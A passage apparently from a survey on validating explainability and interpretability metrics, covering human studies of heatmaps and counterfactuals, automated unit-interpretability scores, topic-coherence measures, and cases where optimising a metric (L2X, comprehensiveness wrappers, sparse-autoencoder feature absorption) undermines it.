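Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that a model will use it, or that it will ignore the others. In Hooker and colleagues' artificial data, the model probably used the 12 "uninformative" features, so a faithful explanation would have lost marks for naming them. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, make the general point that a true explanation to compare with requires perfect knowledge of the model.

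Researchers can reduce this risk by designing tasks that a network can solve well in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld tried this, and their networks for digits and shapes were 99% accurate, which is good evidence that the networks relied on the intended object. But their network for pairs of photographs was only about 77% accurate. When it gave a wrong answer, it may have relied on the wrong photograph, in which case the planted heatmap was the wrong standard.

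Building the algorithm into the weights avoids this problem but makes it less certain that the results will carry over to ordinary networks. Even small changes to an artificial model can affect the results. When Chanin varied his model in several reasonable ways, the correlation between true quality and one metric, spurious correlation removal, ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Some of that spread may be noise, because he ran most of the variations only once. Still, a researcher who tried only one of these models could have concluded that the metric was excellent or useless, depending on the model.

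### Testing whether a metric is reliable

For most trained networks, nobody knows the correct explanation. Hedström and colleagues argue that we then can't test whether a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to, but we can test whether it behaves consistently. Their program, MetaQuantus, makes two kinds of change to an image or to a network's weights. A minor change leaves the predicted class the same, and a disruptive one alters it. The program then calculates four numbers between 0 and 1:

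- **Stable scores.** After a minor change, the metric's scores should have a similar distribution. The program measures this with the average p-value of a statistical test for a difference.
- **Stable rankings.** After a minor change, the metric should rank explanation methods in the same order.
- **Changed scores.** After a disruptive change, the scores should have a different distribution.
- **Lower scores.** After a disruptive change, explanations should score worse than the originals.

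The overall result is the average of the four. On ImageNet, pixel-flipping, a metric related to the deletion score, averaged 0.70. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces random sets of features and correlates the resulting drops in output with the features' attributions, averaged 0.48.

The ranking results show the difference most clearly. The researchers compared three explanation methods, so a metric that ranked them at random would put each in its previous position a third of the time. After minor changes, faithfulness correlation put methods in their previous positions 33% to 34% of the time, no better than random, while pixel-flipping did so 71% to 72% of the time. Someone who used faithfulness correlation to choose the best method for a single image could get a different answer after adding noise too faint to change the prediction.

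The average is harder to interpret. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, the average p-value is about 0.5, so even a very good metric may get only about half the maximum score for stability. It is also unclear whether every metric should react to disruption. One measure of heatmap complexity ranked the methods identically after every minor change, but usually did not score the disrupted explanations as worse. That would be a fault in a faithfulness metric, but it may not be one in a complexity measure, because an explanation of a broken model can be just as simple as an explanation of a working one.

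Chanin ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. He trained four closely related versions three times each and tested whether metrics could distinguish the versions despite the randomness of training. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly could, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different version scored best in each of the three rounds of training, so a developer who had trained each version only once would have chosen the "best" one largely by luck.

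### What a passed check leaves open

A failed check can be enough to reject a claim about a metric, if the check is sound. If a metric scores a perfect explanation below many flawed ones, a developer shouldn't use it to choose between explanations. Passing a check is weaker evidence. Chanin notes that an arbitrary calculation could pass consistency tests if its results were repeatable. Even a metric that finds the planted explanation every time has been tested only against the model.

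The apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues shows why that is not enough. Any metric that compared the eight displayed weights with the model's real ones would have given them a perfect score, but the people who saw them were the worst at predicting the model's output. The researchers had to ask people to discover this. Baer and colleagues later also asked people, using a simulated model whose correct explanations the researchers already knew.

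## Do good scores predict human understanding?

Baer and colleagues made heatmaps worse by an exact amount and measured how much people's predictions got worse. Other researchers have scored explanations from real methods and compared the scores with what people did or said when given those explanations. Most found a weak connection or none, and one group found a strong one. Some of the weak results may be due to noisy human data as much as to bad scores.

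### What would count as evidence

The easiest study to run is a correlational one. A researcher scores several explanation methods for faithfulness, tests each one with people, and checks whether people do better with the higher-scoring methods. But the methods also differ in ways other than faithfulness. Suppose one method produces smooth heatmaps that mark whole objects, while another scatters its marks across the picture. People may do better with the first because it is easier to read, regardless of how faithful it is. Such differences can also hide a real benefit of faithfulness if the more faithful method is harder to read.

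In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes only the scored property and assigns people at random to different levels of it. Lage and colleagues did this when they added lines and concepts to rule sets. Such an experiment can show that a property matters, at least for one task and over the range tested, but not that a particular metric measures the property well.

Medicine has a stricter standard. Trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as cholesterol, because the outcome that matters, such as a heart attack, may take years to appear. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate should capture a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once we know a patient's value on the surrogate, learning which treatment they received should not change our prediction:

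P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

A surrogate should capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. A drug that lowered cholesterol but damaged the heart in some other way would break this rule. For explanations, the surrogate is the score, the treatment is the explanation method, and the outcome is what people can do afterwards, so two methods with the same score should leave people equally capable. The number of features breaks the rule when used as a score in the apartment experiments. People who saw a two-feature model's weights corrected its large mistake less than people who saw the same model as a black box, even though the number of features was the same.

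Prentice's standard is probably too strict to require of every score, but it shows why correlation isn't enough. Even if a score correlates with human understanding, a new method could raise the score without improving that understanding.

The researcher also has to choose which human outcome to measure. Barez and colleagues define the utility of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

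where people predict the model's behaviour on new cases. The second term is needed because people might predict a simple model correctly 80% of the time with no explanation at all. A similar measure for debugging is the increase in the chance that a person fixes a model's error.

### Changing the correctness of a heatmap

Baer and colleagues cite three earlier experiments in which people identified birds, classified architectural styles or solved logic puzzles with an AI system's help, and did worse when its explanations were incorrect. These results don't help much with choosing between explanation methods, because the experiments compared correct explanations with incorrect ones, while methods usually differ by degree. The experiments also measured how well people did the task, which depends on how much they trusted the system as well as on whether they understood it.

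Baer and colleagues wanted a task that participants couldn't solve from prior knowledge or by eye. They generated lines of 200 points, each line a random walk with a bump added somewhere along it. The simulated AI answered "Class A" if the bump pointed up and "Class B" if it pointed down. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the bump was hard to find without help. A heatmap marked the bump's location, but participants still had to work out that its direction decided the answer.

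The researchers made heatmaps less correct by sliding the marked region sideways. At 85% correctness, 85% of the region covered the bump and the rest covered the line next to it. The colours and smoothness stayed the same. Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback.

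| Correctness of the heatmaps | Average share of correct predictions | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 0.544 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 0.525 | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 0.5. Correctness clearly mattered, since people with 70% correct heatmaps scored 0.146 lower than people with fully correct ones, or about three more mistakes in 20. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 0.066, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017, so the true effect could be three extra mistakes in 20 or none. This uncertainty is important because Baer and colleagues think that real methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about this much.

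Accuracy hardly changed between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 0.10 or more. They take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But the 70% group was already at 0.544, so a drop of 0.10 would have put the 55% group below chance. Accuracy may have fallen steadily until it was close to chance. The first two drops, of 0.066 and 0.081, were about the same size, which fits a steady decline as well as a threshold.

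The averages also hide a split between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Worse heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly less accurate.

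Only 14 of the people with fully correct heatmaps could name the rule. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named it, nine described a different rule and two reported no pattern. A pattern in a wavy line is hard to put into words, so some of the nine may have understood more than they wrote. Others may have learned which shapes went with which answer without realising what the shapes had in common.

More troubling, 28 people did not reach 16 correct predictions even though their heatmaps marked exactly the right place. A perfect correctness score would not have revealed this to a developer. The format may have been part of the problem, because when asked what the AI looked for, 23 participants across the four groups described only the coloured regions and did not mention the line underneath.

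Because every group in the experiment received heatmaps, we can't calculate the heatmaps' utility as Barez and colleagues define it, or tell whether the worst ones were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the bump.

The researchers also knew how correct each heatmap was because they had built it. A developer with a real network has to estimate correctness with a metric such as the deletion score. To expect a good score to help people, the developer needs evidence that the metric measures correctness and that correctness helps people. This experiment supports only the second claim, for one simple rule and one kind of error.

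### Ratings of counterfactual explanations

Liedeker and colleagues tested the whole chain at once, from metrics in common use to people, but they measured people's opinions instead of their performance. Their 167 participants rated 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease, with about 24 people rating each one. Four of the questions asked whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The fifth asked whether the model's prediction was accurate, which is a judgement about the model more than about the explanation. The researchers averaged the five answers and compared the result with seven metrics:

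| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features the counterfactual changes |
| Proximity | How large the changes are in total |
| Closeness | How far the altered case is from the nearest training cases |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of one another |
| Oracle score | How strongly two separately trained models agree on the new prediction |
| Trust score | How far the altered case is from the nearest other class, divided by its distance from the predicted class |
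| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, according to SHAP, belongs to features that the counterfactual changes |

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average rating, at 0.307. The other six metrics had correlations within 0.1 of zero. Testing seven metrics makes a chance correlation more likely, but the p-value of 0.004 stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by seven. The relationship is probably real, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in ratings.

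The correlations between metrics and ratings differed by dataset. In the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several of the ratings, between −0.38 and −0.64. In the obesity dataset, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations, between 0.37 and 0.52. No metric had a significant correlation in the heart disease dataset. Because diversity's correlations were negative for mushrooms and positive for obesity, pooling the two datasets would pull its overall correlation towards zero. A developer who had validated diversity on one of them would have been misled on the other.

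Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes in the mushroom explanations. But participants answered from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a lower number was a better rating, and the researchers don't report reversing the scale. If they didn't, the negative correlations mean that people preferred *more* changes and gave worse ratings to explanations with higher trust scores. The correlations would be just as strong either way, but nobody could use the trust score as a proxy without knowing whether higher scores go with better or worse ratings.

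The researchers also tried to predict the ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. On average, the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating every time. In the case they report in most detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best combination used three metrics and accounted for 33% of the variation in ratings. Selecting the best of 127 combinations tends to overstate how well that combination predicts ratings.

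The researchers take the models' general failure as evidence that the metrics don't add useful information to one another. But they always reserved a fifth of each dataset's explanations for testing, leaving only 20 to 24 for training. A model trained on so few examples could fail even if the metrics were informative.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.50 for a single metric within one dataset. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric good enough to stand in for people should reach at least that level. This is fair if the ratings are reliable, but theirs were only modestly so even after averaging, and noise in the ratings limits how strongly any metric can correlate with them.

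Ratings may also be the wrong target, because a metric could match people's ratings perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether they can predict the model. In the heatmap experiment, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55%, although the last two groups barely beat guessing. Baer and colleagues found weak to moderate correlations (0.28 to 0.43) between people's ratings and their accuracy in the fully correct group, and mostly negligible ones in the others.

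### Studies with photographs

The older comparisons of metrics with human performance mostly used photographs. For *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) recruited 320 lay participants. Each person saw an image, the label a classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw an explanation, which was either a heatmap from GradCAM, a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the pixels that best support the label), or the three most similar training images with the same label.

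The researchers then tested three scores that compare a heatmap with a box people had drawn around the object. One checks whether the heatmap's brightest point falls inside the box, and the other two measure how much the marked region and the box overlap. The scores' correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for GradCAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for the other three combinations of heatmap method and dataset.

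These results are weaker evidence against computed scores than they first appear. The study scored heatmaps by their agreement with a human-drawn box, which measures plausibility, and did not test faithfulness metrics such as deletion. The researchers also calculated the correlations only on images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the right answer was always "yes" and the heatmaps could not help anyone catch a mistake. By my count of their trials, only about two people judged each combination of image and explanation. The accuracy for a single image was therefore usually 0, 0.5 or 1, which is so coarse that even an excellent predictor would have trouble correlating with it.

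The same study included a control that is more informative about faithfulness. Some participants saw heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in any picture and has no access to the classifier. On everyday photographs, they judged 72.1% of the labels correctly, which was not significantly different from the 72.6% for people with GradCAM or the 73.9% for people with Extremal Perturbation. On photographs of dog breeds, the control group did significantly better than people with Extremal Perturbation, 61.7% to 56.7%. In this task, then, heatmaps that depended on the classifier gave people no measurable advantage over heatmaps that didn't.

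The task may explain why. Most people can see without help whether a picture shows a bird or a cooking pot, and participants often judged correctly even when the heatmap had missed the object. Those shown similar training images could compare them with the picture, and they did best on everyday photographs, at 76.1%. With dog breeds, which few people know well, the same kind of explanation lowered accuracy to 57.2%, compared with 61.7% for people given no explanation.

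Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, used forward simulation, which makes it harder to succeed by recognising the object alone. They tested 1,150 people in three scenarios and found that the same heatmap method could help much more in one scenario than in another. According to Baer and colleagues, the results showed no clear link between faithfulness metrics and how well people predicted the model's output, and on some datasets people did worse with the methods that scored better. The better-scoring heatmaps may have been more complicated to read.

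Baer and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Kares and others, who compared three heatmap methods on ImageNet using people's opinions, people's performance on objective tasks, and computed metrics. Which method came out best depended on which of these measures was used. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) likewise concludes from experiments with people that computed metrics don't represent what matters to them.

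The agreement among these studies is some evidence. But when researchers compare whole methods, the methods also differ in appearance and complexity, and their scores are often close. This makes it difficult to show whether a metric predicts human understanding.

### A score that predicted human performance

The favourable case began with a large collection of human answers from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), which studied single units in nine image models. A unit here is usually one channel of a layer, which responds to some pattern in the picture. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. About 30 people answered for each unit, and the unit's interpretability was the share who were right.

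More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 of those responses passed the quality checks. When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The researchers used the data to test two plausible proxies. The first was sparseness, since a unit that responds to very few images might have a specific trigger that people can easily spot. But sparseness had no meaningful relationship with how well people did. The second was whether a unit's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, which didn't predict this either. Developers of sparse autoencoders also hope that sparse features will be easier to understand. This result is a reason to check that assumption with people, although it doesn't test their features directly.

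Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, took a different approach and had a program do the participants' task. The program works as follows:

1. It takes the strong examples, the weak examples and the two new images that a person would see.
2. It measures the similarity of each new image to every example, using DreamSim, a network trained partly on human judgements of which pictures look alike.
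3. For each new image q, it calculates m(q), the average similarity to the strong examples minus the average similarity to the weak ones.
4. It converts the difference between the two images into a probability of choosing correctly.

If q₁ is the image that really activates the unit more, the last step is

p = σ(α × [m(q₁) − m(q₂)])

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 meaning a pure guess. The constant α sets how confident the program is, and the researchers fitted it to human results for 5% of the units. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

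Suppose q₁ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₂ has 0.4 and 0.5. Then m is 0.3 for q₁ and −0.1 for q₂, so the program correctly favours q₁. A unit gets a high score if its strong examples look like one another and unlike the weak ones.

The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human performance across units. Each unit's human result is noisy because it comes from about 30 answers, and the researchers estimate that even an ideal predictor would reach a correlation of only about 0.82. If that estimate is right, then once we know a unit's score, knowing its model, layer or anything else about it would barely improve our prediction of human performance. This is close to Prentice's condition for a surrogate, although the researchers did not test that condition directly.

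They also made predictions before collecting new answers. For two models, they picked the untested units with the highest and lowest scores and recruited 236 people to do the usual task. People did best on the units with the highest scores, worse on the randomly chosen units from the earlier study, and worst on the units with the lowest scores. The correlation across the new units was 0.85, partly because they had chosen units with extreme scores.

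The researchers call this a causal test, but they selected different units instead of changing any unit's score, so it lacks the kind of controlled change that Baer and colleagues made. It still tests prediction much better than fitting a score to answers already collected.

The automated score saves a lot of money. The 2023 comparison of nine models cost at least $12,000. The team used the score to measure more than 70 million units in 835 models, and they estimate that doing the same with people would have cost over a billion dollars.

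### Why this proxy worked

Most of the failed scores describe an explanation without representing what a person does with it. Predicting human performance from a unit's sparseness or a heatmap's overlap with a box therefore requires an assumption about how people use the unit or heatmap. The automated score requires a much smaller assumption because the program is given the same images and the same choice as the participants, and is scored on the same answer. Automated interpretability scores for language models imitate a human task in a similar way, and they also agree fairly well with people.

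Imitating the task isn't enough, though. The program also has to judge similarity roughly as people do. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the analysis with two older similarity measures in place of DreamSim:

| Similarity measure | Correlation with people across models | Correlation with people across units |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.98 | About 0.5 |

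All three versions copy the same task, but the LPIPS version is much worse at predicting how well people understand individual units. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had earlier used LPIPS and matched human results only for the early layers of one network. Early layers tend to respond to colours and simple textures, so LPIPS, which measures low-level resemblance, may work there but fail for units that respond to kinds of object.

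*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives some support to this idea. Across six image models, its interpretability scores correlated strongly with how well a model matched people's broad judgements of similarity, such as which things belong to the same category. The authors conclude that grouping things by meaning matters more than matching fine visual detail. However, six models are very few for a correlation.

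The table also shows that averages can mislead. All three scores look excellent when only whole models are compared, which gives no reason to prefer one. But the correlations across models rest on 14 averages, in which many of the errors about single units cancel out. The right-hand column is the relevant one for judging whether a particular unit is understandable.

The score also predicts only a narrow kind of performance. In the standard version of the task, the two new images are among those in all of ImageNet that activate the unit most and least, which makes the choice as easy as possible. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder for two models by drawing the new images from around the 99th percentile of activation. People's accuracy dropped sharply, and fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images made to activate the unit. Units that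 were easy in the standard version were often not easy in the harder one.

People who pass the standard test can therefore recognise a unit's most extreme examples, but may not know how it behaves on the images in between. The 2024 team validated their score against people's answers to the standard test, and it is a good proxy for how well people do on that test. But the harder versions give reason to doubt that doing well on it means understanding the unit.

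## Does a metric stay valid in a new setting or when it is optimised?

Zimmermann and colleagues validated their automated score on image models before anyone had trained or selected a model to do well on it. A developer who applies such a score to a different kind of model, or trains a model to raise it, can't assume it will still track what people understand.

Topic models, which sort the words of a text collection into themes, provide one of the fullest records of how a proxy metric has been used over time. Researchers found that their first proxy failed, validated a replacement with people, and then kept using it after the models had changed.

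### Spotting the word that doesn't belong

A topic model represents each theme in a collection of documents as a topic, which assigns a probability to every word in the collection. People usually see only a topic's most probable words, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting", and use them to work out what the documents are about. In the 2000s, researchers mostly judged these models by held-out likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to documents it was not trained on.

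In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether people could make sense of the topics. Their word-intrusion test mixes a topic's five most probable words with an intruder that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. People pick the word that doesn't belong. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the topic has no clear theme, they can only guess, so the share of people who find the intruder measures how coherent the topic is.

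The researchers fitted three kinds of topic model, including latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 or 150 topics. Eight online workers did each set of tasks. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted unseen documents best, but its topics did worst on the workers' tasks. Overall, models that gave unseen documents a higher likelihood tended to have less coherent topics.

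This comparison involved only nine models per collection. Chang and colleagues note that the correlated model's intruders may have come from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot even if the topics were good. But a second test, in which people picked out the topic that didn't belong to an article, also gave no sign that better likelihood meant better topics.

### Replacing people with word counts

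In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) looked for a computed score that would agree with people's ratings of topics. The best was a simple measure of how often a topic's top words appear near each other in Wikipedia. It agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with one another.

Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, recommended a version called normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI. For two words a and b,

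NPMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))] ÷ [−log P(a, b)]

P(a) is the share of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain a, and P(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. A topic's coherence score is the total over all pairs of its top words, usually divided by the number of pairs.

Suppose "storm" and "hurricane" each appear in 1% of the stretches and appear together in 0.1%. By chance they would appear together in 0.01%, so the actual rate is ten times higher. With base-10 logarithms, the NPMI is log(10) ÷ −log(0.001) = 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33. Words that appear together only as often as expected by chance score 0, and words that always appear together score 1.

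Lau and colleagues tested the score on the topics from the 2009 study by averaging it over each model's topics and comparing the averages with people's ratings. When they counted words in texts from the same source as the topics, the correlation was 0.90 for Wikipedia and 0.98 for the *New York Times*. The version without normalisation had done well on both collections in the 2010 study. Here it reached 0.97 for the newspaper but only 0.49 for Wikipedia, so its validity depended on the texts even with the same models and the same kind of rating.

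The high correlations are also for averages over whole models. Results from an automated word-intrusion test mostly correlated above 0.9 with people's success across models in the same-source comparisons, but only at 0.55 to 0.65 across single topics. Two groups of people agreed with each other at about 0.75, so the program was useful for single topics but clearly worse than asking more people.

### When the models changed

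Developers later built topic models from neural networks. Many of these models use word representations learned from which words occur near each other, and NPMI measures similar information. Such a model might therefore score highly on NPMI without its topics being any clearer to a reader.

*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on neural topic models. All 40 claimed better topic coherence, but none tested this systematically with people. Three quarters of the papers didn't state which texts they had used to count words, so other researchers couldn't reliably reproduce their scores.

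Hoyle and colleagues tested whether the scores still tracked human judgement by comparing LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and newspaper articles. They tried 164 settings for each model and kept the versions with the highest NPMI. At least 15 people then judged each topic, either by rating it from 1 to 3 or by looking for an intruder. D-VAE was clearly first on NPMI and LDA clearly second. People did better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics but gave higher ratings to LDA's.

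The researchers also estimated how often a coherence score would lead a developer to the wrong conclusion. They repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as competing models. In 31% to 48% of the cases where NPMI differed significantly between the sets, depending on the texts and the task, the human results showed no meaningful difference. For the best version of another coherence score, this happened about a fifth of the time.

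NPMI still had some value, with correlations with human results of between 0.17 and 0.48 across single topics. The study's design may also explain some of the weakness, because keeping only the versions with the highest NPMI probably reduced the variation among topics, which usually lowers correlations. But a developer choosing between good models faces the same problem.

Three newspaper topics show how the score and people came apart:

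| Some of the topic's top words | NPMI | Average rating | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |

The first topic consists of abbreviations from financial reports, which people who don't read such reports are unlikely to know. Participants said they knew the words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. The NPMI formula helps explain why obscure topics score well. Suppose two rare words each appear in one of every 100,000 stretches of text and appear together in one of every million. Each appears with the other one time in ten, just as "storm" and "hurricane" did, but their NPMI is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, which is twice as high.

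The second topic comes from property listings. Someone who studies the newspaper might recognise it at once, so the low human scores may partly be due to the choice of participants. When the researchers excluded answers from participants who didn't know the words, D-VAE's results improved, but the automated scores still exaggerated the differences between models.

### When a score becomes a target

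Hoyle and colleagues ask whether topic coherence is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Their experiment can't settle this, because they selected all three models, including LDA, for high NPMI. Selection alone therefore doesn't explain why D-VAE's advantage was so much larger on NPMI than in people's judgements. The new kind of model probably mattered too.

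A proxy can fail under optimisation because there is usually more than one way to raise it. If people fit ordinary topic models and then calculate NPMI, a high score may well mean the topics are clear. But if a program searches for topics that raise NPMI, it may find ones full of rare abbreviations. Researchers have found clearer examples in rationales, faithfulness metrics and sparse autoencoders.

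### Hiding the answer in the choice of pixels

Some explanation methods train a selector to choose a few features of an input and a predictor to classify the input from those features alone. In text models of this kind, one network selects snippets and passes them to another. The training objective rewards accurate predictions from few features, which seems like a reasonable definition of a good rationale.

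In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) show that L2X, a method of this kind, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to tell ten digits apart. The selector had classified the digit itself and passed on the answer through its choice of pixel. A pixel in the top left corner might mean "seven", for example. The researchers also prove that, if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a penalty on extra features never selects more than one feature.

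A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a model that predicts deaths among patients with chest pain might use either a heart scan or a chest X-ray, depending on the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury. The selector could read the troponin level and pass on only the scan. The predictor would predict just as well, but the explanation would omit the reason for using the scan.

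Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X to detect hidden codes. It is a separate network trained to predict the digit from images with random pixels hidden. Because it isn't trained on the selector's choices, it can't learn the code. Its accuracy on the single pixels L2X selected was 11.4%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. ROAR would not reliably detect the problem, because a model retrained on the selected pixels could also learn the code.

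They also trained a new method, REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random selections, as EVAL-X's does. It reached 86.7% under EVAL-X, which isn't surprising given how similar the two procedures are. A better test had two radiologists rank four methods by whether the selected parts of 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for the next best method. Optimising something close to a metric can therefore improve explanations, if the metric has no easy shortcut for training to exploit.

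EVAL-X was less informative about the other three methods. Its accuracy for them ranged from 51.7% to 54.0%, and the radiologists ranked them in the opposite order. With only 300 test images, accuracy differences this small could easily be noise.

### Better faithfulness scores for the same explanations

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised a model's scores for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which depend on its confidence without the rationale and with the rationale alone. Its predictions on complete texts, and the words highlighted in them, stayed essentially the same. The researchers put the model inside a larger program that works as follows:

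1. It detects whether the input is a complete text, a rationale alone, or a text with its rationale removed.
2. If the text is complete, it returns the original model's prediction.
3. If the input is a rationale alone, it returns full confidence in the original prediction.
4. If the rationale is missing, it returns zero confidence in that prediction.

Suppose the original model is 0.7 confident that a film review is positive, and 0.4 confident without the rationale. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. The larger program replaces the 0.4 with 0, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the highest value possible for that review.

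On film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for rationales based on attention. Comprehensiveness for randomly highlighted words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's 0.38 on the original model. Sufficiency improved much less, because the model was already confident when given only the rationale.

The scores accurately describe how the larger program treats incomplete reviews, but its users would submit complete ones. The trick also requires changing the model, so someone comparing two explanation methods on one fixed model can't use it. It is a greater risk when a company builds the model and also reports how faithful its explanations are, or when researchers use comprehensiveness to compare different models.

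Hsia and colleagues then showed that a method can score well under EVAL-X without checking which words the model used. Their method took the model's prediction for each film review and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per review, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the model's own 92.5% to pass the test for hidden codes. The high score is understandable because these words are evidence for the label.

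They accept optimising a benchmark if serious efforts to raise the score lead to the improvement people want. Reducing errors on ImageNet, for instance, required real advances in computer vision. They argue that these explanation metrics fail this standard.

### Features that go silent

Sparse autoencoders are trained to use few features at once. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that this training goal can make a feature misleading.

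Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". If each has a strength of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ, where λ is the weight the developer gives to sparsity. But the autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leave the first feature inactive. If the two original directions are perpendicular and every direction has length 1, the combined feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as good.

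Chanin and colleagues studied an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found a feature that was active on most words starting with S but silent on "short". The description "starts with S" doesn't mention this exception. The first-letter information had moved to a separate "short" feature, which they call feature absorption. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model became much less likely to name S as the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from that feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

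The problem also appeared in an experiment with four planted features. An autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with a more general one, the autoencoder learned to turn off the general feature whenever the specific one was present.

To measure how common this is in real models, they trained a simple classifier to recognise each word's first letter from the activations, and calculated

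absorption rate = words with detected absorption ÷ words the classifier gets right

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. The rate was higher in sparser autoencoders and in those with more features. A developer who lowers L0 may therefore improve the standard sparsity score while making features less reliable. If someone uses a feature to detect deception, for example, it may fail to activate on a deceptive case because a more specific feature has absorbed that case.

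Varying an autoencoder's size or sparsity did not solve the problem. Chanin and colleagues suggested looking for training penalties that allow for both general and specific features. The later Matryoshka design attempts this by requiring small groups of features to rebuild the activations on their own, so a general feature is less likely to stop activating on cases that a specific feature covers.

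The absorption rate also becomes a target when developers use it to choose designs. The metric counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates. A new design could therefore lower the rate without making its descriptions more reliable, either by spreading the absorbed information over several features or by keeping the general feature very slightly active.

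### What a validation has to state

In the 2014 evidence, average NPMI tracked online workers' ratings of the top words from three kinds of topic model, fitted to news and Wikipedia articles. This is too narrow to support the general claim that NPMI agrees with human judgement. The evidence is also limited to topics that nobody had selected for their NPMI, since they came from the 2009 study and researchers only later started using coherence scores to choose models.

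A validation should therefore state the class of model, the data and the task. A score may work on LDA's topics but exaggerate the advantage of a neural model. The task matters because ratings and word intrusion, which had a correlation of 0.90 or more across models in 2014, favoured different models by 2021.

Who uses the topics matters because topics that confuse online workers may be clear to a specialist, and vice versa. Hoyle and colleagues argue that researchers should start from the needs of the people who analyse a particular collection, because collections and analysts differ.

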